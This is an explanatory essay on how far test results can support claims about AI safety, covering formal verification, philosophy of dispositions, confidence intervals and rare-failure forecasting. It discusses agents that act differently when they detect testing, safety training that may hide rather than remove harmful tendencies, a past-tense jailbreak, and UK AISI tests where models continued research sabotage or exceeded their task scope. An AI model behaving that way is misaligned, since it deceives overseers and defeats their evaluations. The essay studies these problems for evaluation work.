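After training, a model consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Someone might therefore object that a model is just a program, and that anyone who has the weights can deduce what it will do.

This is partly right. A language model writes one token at a time. For each possible next token $i$, the program computes a score $z_i$ from the weights and the text so far, and usually turns the scores into probabilities:

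$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often less likely tokens appear. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Given the weights, the exact input, the settings and the random numbers, anyone with a large enough computer can work out the reply.

Because of the random choice, the same model can give different answers to the same question. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, both answers will be common. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, but replies may still differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 1000 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001. Real computers keep more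 digits, but the order in which they add can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests a server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

Someone who knew the random numbers and the order of every addition could still deduce the reply. The more serious problem for the objection is that an evaluation score contains none of this information. Many different sets of weights would produce the same 0 in 3,000. A developer who has the weights can run the model on a new question to see how it answers, but that is another test, and its result does not follow from the earlier score.

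The developer also cannot know in advance what users will type. If the model is an agent that browses the web, its later inputs include pages that have not been written yet, and which pages it opens depends on what it has already done. To deduce that the model will never do X, the developer would need to show that none of the inputs it might receive leads to X, and running the model on inputs one at a time will not show that.

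### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A neural network consists of many simple units, and a typical unit might take two numbers $a$ and $b$ and output $\max(0,\,2a-b)$. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2a-b$ lies between $-1$ and 2, which proves that the output cannot exceed 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Verification programs carry such bounds through a whole network, and split the range of inputs into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose to show whether the claim being checked is true.

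In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more sophisticated method on a set of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and took five numbers as input, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The researchers proved that, over a specified range of inputs, dozens of these networks never advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The theorem is about the numbers that enter the network, so the aircraft may still collide, without contradicting the theorem, if a faulty sensor reports that the other aircraft is far away.

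Large language models have vastly more units, which makes it harder to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Someone would also have to define "harmful advice" mathematically, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether advice does harm can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. They consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read its beliefs.

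Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof covering all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Its proponents argue that tests alone cannot support strong enough guarantees for the most dangerous systems, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

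A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system will be safe for $n$ steps, and the world model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues say that we should then believe the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this is about 99.9%. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, it is only about 37%, although the proof is just as valid.

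Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to the complete sets of rules that such proofs need, and even with them, accurate data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker makes a similar objection about biology, estimating that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

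Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they are true. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of formal verification replied instead that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. The supporter also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. That forecast was right, but being better at proving theorems does not establish whether the premises describe the world correctly.

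The reply about design also applies to an argument from computational complexity. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, and reports a proof that the problem of a system checking its own meaning is NP-complete, even in simplified forms. Roughly, no known method solves every case quickly, but particular cases may still be manageable. Verifying networks like those in the aircraft study is also NP-complete, yet Katz and colleagues verified many of them.

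Recent work has concentrated on settings where people can write precise specifications. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities. It describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct, and says that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped selecting a team for one part of the programme and was widening another, a set of tools for mathematical assurance, to include the verification of software and hardware. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, ARIA now envisages fleets of AI agents using these tools to produce formally verified products.

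Others want to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed and predict well, and that they keep updating them. Good prediction alone would not be enough, because errors can also enter through what the system observes and remembers, or through how it evaluates and carries out its plans, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*.

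### Deducing a probability

A deduction can also have a probability as its conclusion. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to work out how failures of individual parts combine into a failure of the whole, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as deduction in probabilistic logic. Suppose a company passes each request through two filters, and each filter misses 1 harmful request in 100. If the misses are independent,

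$$P(\text{both miss})=\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The figure of 1 in 10,000 follows with certainty from the premises, one of which is that the filters fail independently. Without that premise, we can deduce only that at most 1 in 100 harmful requests get past both filters. In a million harmful requests, the expected number of misses could then be as high as 10,000, rather than 100.

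Predictions stated as probabilities also need provisos. Hempel considered the suggestion that scientists could account for exceptions by replacing "the magnets will line up" with "the magnets will probably line up". He answered that the theory of magnetism cannot supply the probability, because it contains no information about how often draughts and stray magnetic fields occur. The same problem applies to the company's filters. The figure of 1 in 100 comes from some set of harmful requests, and it may be wrong for the requests that people send next year. Doubts about the figure of 1 in 10,000 should therefore concern how the company measured each filter, and whether a request that gets past one is likely to get past the other, rather than the multiplication.

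## Predictions that hold unless something interferes

A developer who cannot rule out exceptions can still make a prediction that allows for them. Suppose a company tests an office agent, a model that handles a firm's files and email. In 400 runs in a simulated firm, the agent never deletes a file it was told to leave alone. The company tells customers to expect the same in their offices unless something interferes. The company is not guaranteeing this behaviour or estimating how often it will occur.

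People often reason this way about ordinary objects. Pollock expects his keys to fall when he drops them, because dropped things usually fall, though a tornado could carry them off. He calls this pattern the statistical syllogism: this is an A, an A is very probably a B, so (defeasibly) this is a B. One premise is about a probability, but the conclusion is simply that the keys will fall.

Such predictions need provisos like Hempel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also presume that a factor makes no difference unless they have evidence that it does. For example, the company has tested the agent with only two email providers but assumes that it will behave the same with whichever provider a customer uses.

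### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

Suppose a customer reports that the agent deleted a protected folder of tax records. The report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think that the agent does delete protected files. But the customer may be mistaken. If the firm's logs show that an employee deleted the folder by hand, the logs defeat this defeater, and the company can return to its original expectation.

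Now suppose that no customer has complained, but an engineer examines the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. The engineer finds that the harness made the protected folders read-only, so any attempt to delete a file in them would have failed, and that it recorded only completed deletions. The count of zero is correct, and the engineer has found no sign that the agent tried to delete anything. But the finding is an undercutting defeater because the count would have been zero whatever the agent tried, so it no longer supports the company's expectation.

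The company should investigate the incident that the customer reported and perhaps warn other customers. In response to the engineer's discovery, it should repeat the tests with folders that the agent can change. If the harness had blocked deletions in only 100 of the 400 runs, the other 300 would still count as evidence. If a fuller log records twelve failed attempts by the agent to delete protected files, the company also has a rebutting defeater.

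Pollock points out that someone can also defeat a conclusion without new information, by reasoning further and finding an objection they had missed. The engineers may have known that the folders were read-only but never connected this with the clean result.

Pollock's theory is less helpful when the evidence on one side is stronger. He says that his main account works only if all reasons are equally good, and he was dissatisfied with his first attempt to extend it. A company weighing 400 test runs against one angry email therefore has to use its own judgement.

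### Masks and antidotes

Philosophers once commonly held that a fragile glass is simply one that would break if struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis and argues that it is false, though he accepts it as a rough generalisation.

A glass wrapped in thick packing is one counterexample, because it survives a blow but is as fragile as before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, Mark Johnston called such protection a mask in 1992, and Alexander Bird called it an antidote in 1998. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) says that a disposition normally shows itself through a combination of the thing's own properties and suitable surroundings. An antidote interferes with the surroundings. For example, the drug dimercaprol can save someone who has swallowed arsenic, but the arsenic is still as poisonous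 as before.

*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) discusses another of Bird's examples. A uranium pile is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but a safety mechanism inserts boron rods that prevent it. Similarly, a model may write instructions for a weapon when asked, but an AI company's safety filter blocks them before the user sees them.

The filter has different effects on two inferences:

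- **From disposition to conduct:** the model tends to write such instructions, so users will receive them. Learning about the filter is a reason to expect the opposite.
- **From conduct to disposition:** users never received such instructions, so the model does not tend to write them. Learning about the filter removes the support for this conclusion but is no evidence that the conclusion is false.

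Lewis describes Willie, a weak and peaceful man who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, the safety of a filtered product may belong to the filter.

We could try to avoid talk of masks by building the exceptions into the description. Lewis suggests describing a poison as something that kills if swallowed without its antidote, and he suspects that the two approaches may differ only in where we record the exceptions. Bird replies that nobody can list every antidote, and that a blanket exception causes another problem. Suppose we call something poisonous if it kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. A man takes dimercaprol, which is an antidote to some poisons but not to cobra venom, and then dies of a cobra bite. We can't explain his death by saying that the venom was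 poisonous in this sense, because he had taken an antidote. Claiming only that a model is safe "with safeguards" has the same problem. A filter for malware will not stop instructions for a nerve agent, so a safety claim should specify which safeguard covers which harm.

Training is a harder case because whatever holds the behaviour back is inside the model. Bird imagines an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he is no longer irascible, but if he only bites his tongue, he still is. Likewise, training a model to refuse requests about bombs may remove its tendency to answer or only hide it.

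Philosophers disagree about whether the thing that interferes with a disposition can be part of the object itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sungho Choi's view that a glass is not fragile if its own structure would toughen it whenever someone struck it, and cites several critics of that view. A developer can test whether anything a user might do, such as putting a request in the past tense, brings back the suppressed answers without settling that question.

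### Finks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described an imaginary machine called an electro-fink. It is connected to a dead wire and makes the wire live the moment a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is therefore dead, even though it would carry current if something touched it. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead at the first touch. Lewis notes that a fast circuit-breaker is enough to do this. Testing either wire by touching it gives the wrong answer about its state before the test.

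An evaluation can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it would be in deployment. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent steals passwords by leaving a file of them in plain view. The file is so easy to find that the agent infers it is being tested and leaves the file alone. The bait has suppressed the behaviour it was meant to trigger. Another evaluator tells the agent to reach its goal by any means, and it takes the passwords, although it would never do so for an ordinary user.

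The comparison with the electro-fink is inexact because the machine changes the wire, whereas a model's weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. It may be more accurate to say that the agent is disposed to steal passwords when it thinks nobody is watching, and that the bait never created that condition. Voudouris and colleagues list signs of monitoring among the conditions that can affect a propensity. On their approach, evaluators should deliberately vary those signs and see how the behaviour changes.

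Lewis has an example that is closer to some company practices. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis says it is still fragile because it is identical to the unprotected glasses from the same production line. A company might similarly watch an outside evaluator's requests and update its model at the first sign of a problem. The evaluator's later tests would then provide little evidence about the model that was in use before the update.

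In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek agrees that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck. He thinks a thing's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings. A match is disposed to light in his kitchen but not in a vacuum. He suggests naming the environment when we describe a disposition, which is sensible advice for evaluators whoever is right about the glass. "This model, with this filter, under this company's monitoring, refuses such requests" is much less likely to mislead than "this model refuses such requests".

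Failures can mislead too. In an example from Lewis, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound of a styrofoam dish being struck, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish broke because it was struck, but it wasn't fragile. Similarly, an agent might give the correct command to delete one old file, and a faulty script might then delete the whole folder. A grader who looks only at the missing folder will blame the agent.

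### Dispositions as proportions

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition that allows for all these exceptions. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), they argue that analyses using a single "if" statement face five problems besides masks and finks. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* explains one of these problems with Manley and Wasserman's example of a sturdy concrete block. The block withstands almost anything, but it will break if someone drops it on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. A precise "if" statement about breaking is therefore true of the block, even though the block isn't fragile. Similarly, a crystal glass that would survive one peculiar drop is still fragile.

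Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the condition to arise, such as a fall from one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. A packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the cases where it isn't packed. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases. The proportion need not be high. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man called Fred who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings.

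Dispositions can be connected with rates. If there are 10,000 different ways to ask a model for dangerous advice and it would give the advice in response to 300 of them, or 3%, it can still be true that the model tends to refuse.

Chance complicates the definition. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every fall. If a case counts only when the object definitely would break, then no case counts and the object is not fragile, which is absurd. Language models raise the same problem because they pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving dangerous advice whenever someone asks. No request would definitely produce the advice. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably", but 2% is not probable, so still no request would count. Vetter prefers to count complete possible courses of events, in each of which the object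 either breaks or doesn't. For the model, about 2% of these would include the dangerous advice, which is the right answer.

The proposal also leaves open what proportion is suitable, and Vetter asks, "Suitable for what?" She suggests that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of falls. But if we count every situation the thing could be in, including standing in a cupboard, it might break in less than 1%. So the meaning of "honest" or "safe" does not determine what failure rate a regulator should accept.

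The proportion also depends on which cases count and how much weight each gets. Suppose testers send an agent 100 requests for a customer's private data. The agent refuses the 90 ordinary requests but agrees to the 10 from someone posing as a manager in a hurry.

| How the requests count | Proportion in which the agent gives the data away |
|---|---|
| Every test request counts equally | 10% |
| By their share of real requests, if 1 in 1,000 comes from a supposed manager in a hurry | 0.1% |
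| By what a thief who knows the trick would send | 100% |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is extremely difficult to make sense of such proportions, partly because so many factors affect the weights and partly because there may be infinitely many cases. The second difficulty is smaller for a model that limits prompt length, because the number of possible prompts is finite. But counting them all equally would be useless, because nearly all possible strings of 100 tokens are gibberish. Voudouris and colleagues would instead record how the probability of the behaviour changes between conditions, which requires choosing weights only if someone wants a single overall rate.

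### Whether default expectations are enough

A company could give no rates and predict only that the agent will not delete protected files unless something interferes. People manage most of their lives with such default expectations, and Pollock doubts that any sophisticated reasoner in a somewhat unpredictable world could do without them. But they work well for familiar things such as keys and dogs partly because people know what tends to interfere, and people seldom know this about a new model.

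Another argument is that developers may have no honest probability to give. Nobody has a record from which to calculate the chance that someone will invent a new way around a model's safeguards next spring, and a made-up figure of 1 in 10,000 could mislead people more than a plain warning. Pollock argues that reasoning entirely with probabilities would be impossible, because even a person with only 300 beliefs would need about $10^{90}$ conditional probabilities, more than there are particles in the universe. That objection applies to a general theory of reasoning, but a developer needs only a few probabilities and can honestly give a wide range for each.

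A more serious difficulty is that default expectations can each be reasonable but contradict known facts when combined. Suppose a company stores 1,000 conversations, and an automatic counter shows that exactly one contains a serious failure, but the company has lost the record of which one. Each conversation has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so by the statistical syllogism the company may conclude that the first is clean, and likewise for each of the others. Together these conclusions imply that there was no failure, which the company knows is false. This is a version of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, it seems reasonable to conclude that any given ticket will lose, although one must win.

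A similar problem arises before release, when nobody knows whether there will be a failure. If each of 1,000 conversations has a 99.9% chance of being clean and failures are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

The company can be confident about any one conversation, but the probability of at least one failure across all the conversations is about 63%.

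Pollock answers the paradox by arguing that the conclusions defeat one another. If the other 999 conversations are clean, this one must contain the failure, so each argument that a conversation is clean faces an equally good argument that it is not. The company should therefore conclude only that each conversation is very probably clean. This removes the contradiction but replaces the default expectation with a probability. A defender of defaults can answer that Pollock's reply applies only when the company knows there is a failure. However, a company planning a million conversations with a model that occasionally fails is close to knowing that there will be one.

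Kyburg's reply, as Pollock reports it, is to accept each of the 1,000 conclusions but not combine them, a habit he called "conjunctivitis". On this view, a user can reasonably expect any one conversation to be clean, but a regulator can't reasonably expect that all of them will be.

Pollock objects that this would rule out good reasoning. A pollster records the answers of 100 people and is 99% sure of each record. If certainty works like probability, she can be only about 37% sure that all her records are correct, so she could not report that 79 people preferred product A. Pollock finds this ridiculous. It is less ridiculous for a safety evaluation, because one missed failure makes a count of zero false, whereas one mistake would hardly matter to the pollster. If the developer from earlier sections is 99.9% sure of each of 3,000 clean verdicts, and errors are independent, the chance that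 all of them are right is only about 5%.

A defender of defaults might also argue that conversations differ from lottery tickets when a model's failures have a special cause, such as a broken tool. A ticket can win without anything going wrong, but such a model fails only when something interferes, so it is reasonable to expect all 1,000 conversations to be clean unless something does. This argument does not cover a model that has a small chance of producing harmful text in any conversation, because that kind of failure needs no more explanation than a winning ticket does.

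Default expectations also leave out how bad the exceptions are. "Expect no mistakes, unless something interferes" could be equally true of an agent that sometimes copies an email to the wrong colleague and one that sometimes wipes a client's records. The company can partly fix this by stating a separate expectation for each kind of harm and requiring better evidence where the harm is worse.

This is enough for some decisions. A customer who knows the agent could wipe records should keep backups, however rarely it happens. But to decide how many people to employ to restore lost records, the company needs to know roughly how many customers will call each month.

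## Turning test results into a probability

A company that wants to know how many failures to prepare for must estimate a failure rate from counts such as 0 failures in 3,000 tests. The calculation is simplest if the developer drew the tests at random from the mix of requests, tools, users and pressures that the model will encounter in deployment. Real tests seldom match deployment that closely, so the results of this calculation are the best that a count alone can support.

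### A clean record

If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$.

| True failure rate | Chance of 0 failures in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A clean record therefore all but rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but it is hardly any help in telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. By convention, statisticians often rule out the rates at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound:

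$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. For 3,000 tests the bound is about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The developer would need 3 million tests with no failures to bring the bound down to 1 in a million.

The "95%" means that if many developers calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.1% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the tests.

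### When the count is not zero

For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the usual exact method is the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

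Most software calculates these limits from the beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of $\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)$, a formula used in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). The upper limit is the 97.5% point of $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026).

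If the developer had found 3 failures in 3,000 conversations, the interval would be 0.02% to 0.29%, or about 2,000 to 29,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Small samples give much wider intervals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, so the interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its test in 9 of 43 runs, which gives an interval of 10% to 36%.

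When testing finds no failures, the lower limit on the model's failure rate is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major limitation because, when failures are rare, developers need an enormous number of samples to get a lower limit above zero. Until they see a failure, they cannot tell a model that fails once in a million conversations from one that never fails.

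### Degrees of belief about the next conversations

Bayesian statistics answers a more direct question, which is how likely the next conversations are to be clean. It starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the tests, and updates it on the results. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the updated density for the rate $p$ is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. Averaging the chance of $m$ more clean conversations over this density gives

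$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the next conversation has a 99.97% chance of being clean. The chance that the next 3,000 are all clean is 3,001/6,001, or about one half, and for the next 10 million it is 0.03%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same rule for software that runs continuously in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no particular beliefs about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failure.

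A uniform prior is a strange thing to believe about a chatbot. It gives a 50% chance that the model fails in more than half of its conversations, which anyone who had used the model for an afternoon could rule out. Other priors give very different answers from the same 3,000 clean tests:

| Belief before the tests | Chance that the next 3,000 are clean | Chance that the next 10 million are clean |
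|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 0.03% |
| The same, updated on 30,000 earlier clean tests | 92% | 0.3% |
| 50% chance that the model never fails; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| 50% chance that the model never fails; otherwise it fails once in 100,000 conversations | 98.5% | 51% |

The third prior makes the developer almost certain that the model will never fail, because nearly all the failure rates it allows are high enough that 3,000 tests would have exposed them. The fourth prior allows only one non-zero rate, which is so low that a clean record is hardly evidence against it. The developer's belief that the model never fails therefore rises only from 50% to 51%.

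Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern. In their example, a buyer requires a program to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. To be satisfied after a failure-free test, the buyer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer the Bayesian method, because it gives a probability for the event people care about and makes them state their assumptions. That is a good reason to use it, provided that developers publish their prior and show how the result changes under priors a sceptic might hold.

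### Related tests

The exact interval is valid only if the tests are independent and drawn in the same way. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the interval to automated control systems, meets this condition by sampling a new starting state and new random disturbances for every trial.

Sets of test conversations are often less varied. Suppose the developer wrote 100 storylines and had another model produce 30 versions of each. If all versions of a storyline pass or fail together, there are really only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.1%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

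$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(s-1)\rho},$$

where $s$ is the number of versions per storyline and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 770 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%.

The developer can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean record, because every version of every storyline passed. The developer could estimate it by running the same tests on a weaker model that sometimes fails. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count each storyline as one test.

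### The UK tests for sabotage

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers checked the transcripts and found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted.

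UK AISI gives the number of scenarios rather than the number of runs, so the interval here treats each scenario as one test. For each model, 0 in 297 gives an upper bound of

$$1-0.05^{1/297}\approx 1.0\%.$$

A company that gave one of these models 10,000 similar tasks could not rule out about 100 acts of sabotage. With a uniform prior, the chance that another 297 scenarios would all be clean is 298/595, or about one half. Running the same scenarios again would give more information about those scenarios but little about others.

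Even the 1% bound assumes that the scenarios are independent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute built an earlier set of scenarios by combining settings of four factors, including the purpose of the research and whether the tested model was working alone. A model that objects to one purpose may sabotage many of the scenarios that share it. If the 297 scenarios are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the bound rises to 5.8%.

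The count also depends on how evaluators define a failure. In the earlier tests, the AI model running each scenario could back up in the conversation and try another approach, so one scenario could have several branches. Suppose the tested model sabotages the work in the first of four branches and behaves well in the rest. The scenario counts as 0 if evaluators score only the last branch, 1 if they count a failure in any branch, and 0.25 if they average all four. Souly and colleagues keep these three measures separate.

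The AI graders flagged some transcripts as sabotage in both rounds of testing. Human reviewers attributed the flags they checked to grader error, but in the earlier round they checked only some of the flags. Nobody knows how much sabotage the graders missed. If they caught only half of the sabotage that occurred, the upper bound on the true rate would double to about 2%.

In a second test, UK AISI gave the models a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Whether chance could explain these differences depends on the number of cases. If Mythos Preview continued in 7 of 100 cases and Opus 4.6 in 3 of 100, the intervals are 2.9% to 13.9% and 0.6% to 8.5%, and chance could easily explain the gap. If the counts were 70 and 30 in 1,000, the intervals would be 5.5% to 8.8% and 2.0%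 to 4.3%, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

### Failures too rare to observe

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear reactor software long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would be too little evidence to estimate the failure rate precisely.

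Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence, such as the developer's track record, could fill the gap. If a method of building software has met its target in all of $n$ earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the chance that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes, this is only 6/7, or about 86%. They concluded that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test helps, but not nearly enough.

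Repairing a fault in a program may introduce a new one, so engineers can regain their confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. A company that retrains a model after finding a failure has the same problem, and it should not simply add the tests the new model passes to those the old model passed.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that safety does not depend on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

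Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in one way, which is that a company can run many test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli allow that testing can work for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. A company might therefore be able to run the 30 million failure-free conversations needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10 million. But those conversations could not be minor variations on one another, and all of them would have to be graded. A grader that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to read. Even with that bound, a service with a billion conversations a year could have 100 failures a year.

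### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test that produces no harmful answers can still help estimate how likely they are. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a request it refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

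The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score higher.
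4. Extend the line to find the score that one request in $n$ would exceed, where $n$ is the number of requests expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Suppose the riskiest 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If the line continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have $10^{-1}$. A developer who saw no harmful answers to 1,000 requests would then have reason to expect that one of the next 100,000 requests will produce a harmful answer about one time in ten.

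Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error for safety. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

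Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed answer, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The researchers simulated deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The method also assumes that test requests and deployment requests come from the same source. That assumption fails if attackers change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

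Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this kind of forecast can be badly wrong even when the test and deployment requests come from the same source. If dangerous requests are rare, a small test may contain none, and the line then describes only the safer requests. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of requests. A test of 44 requests usually included no such attack, but a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. They also measured the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and the worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

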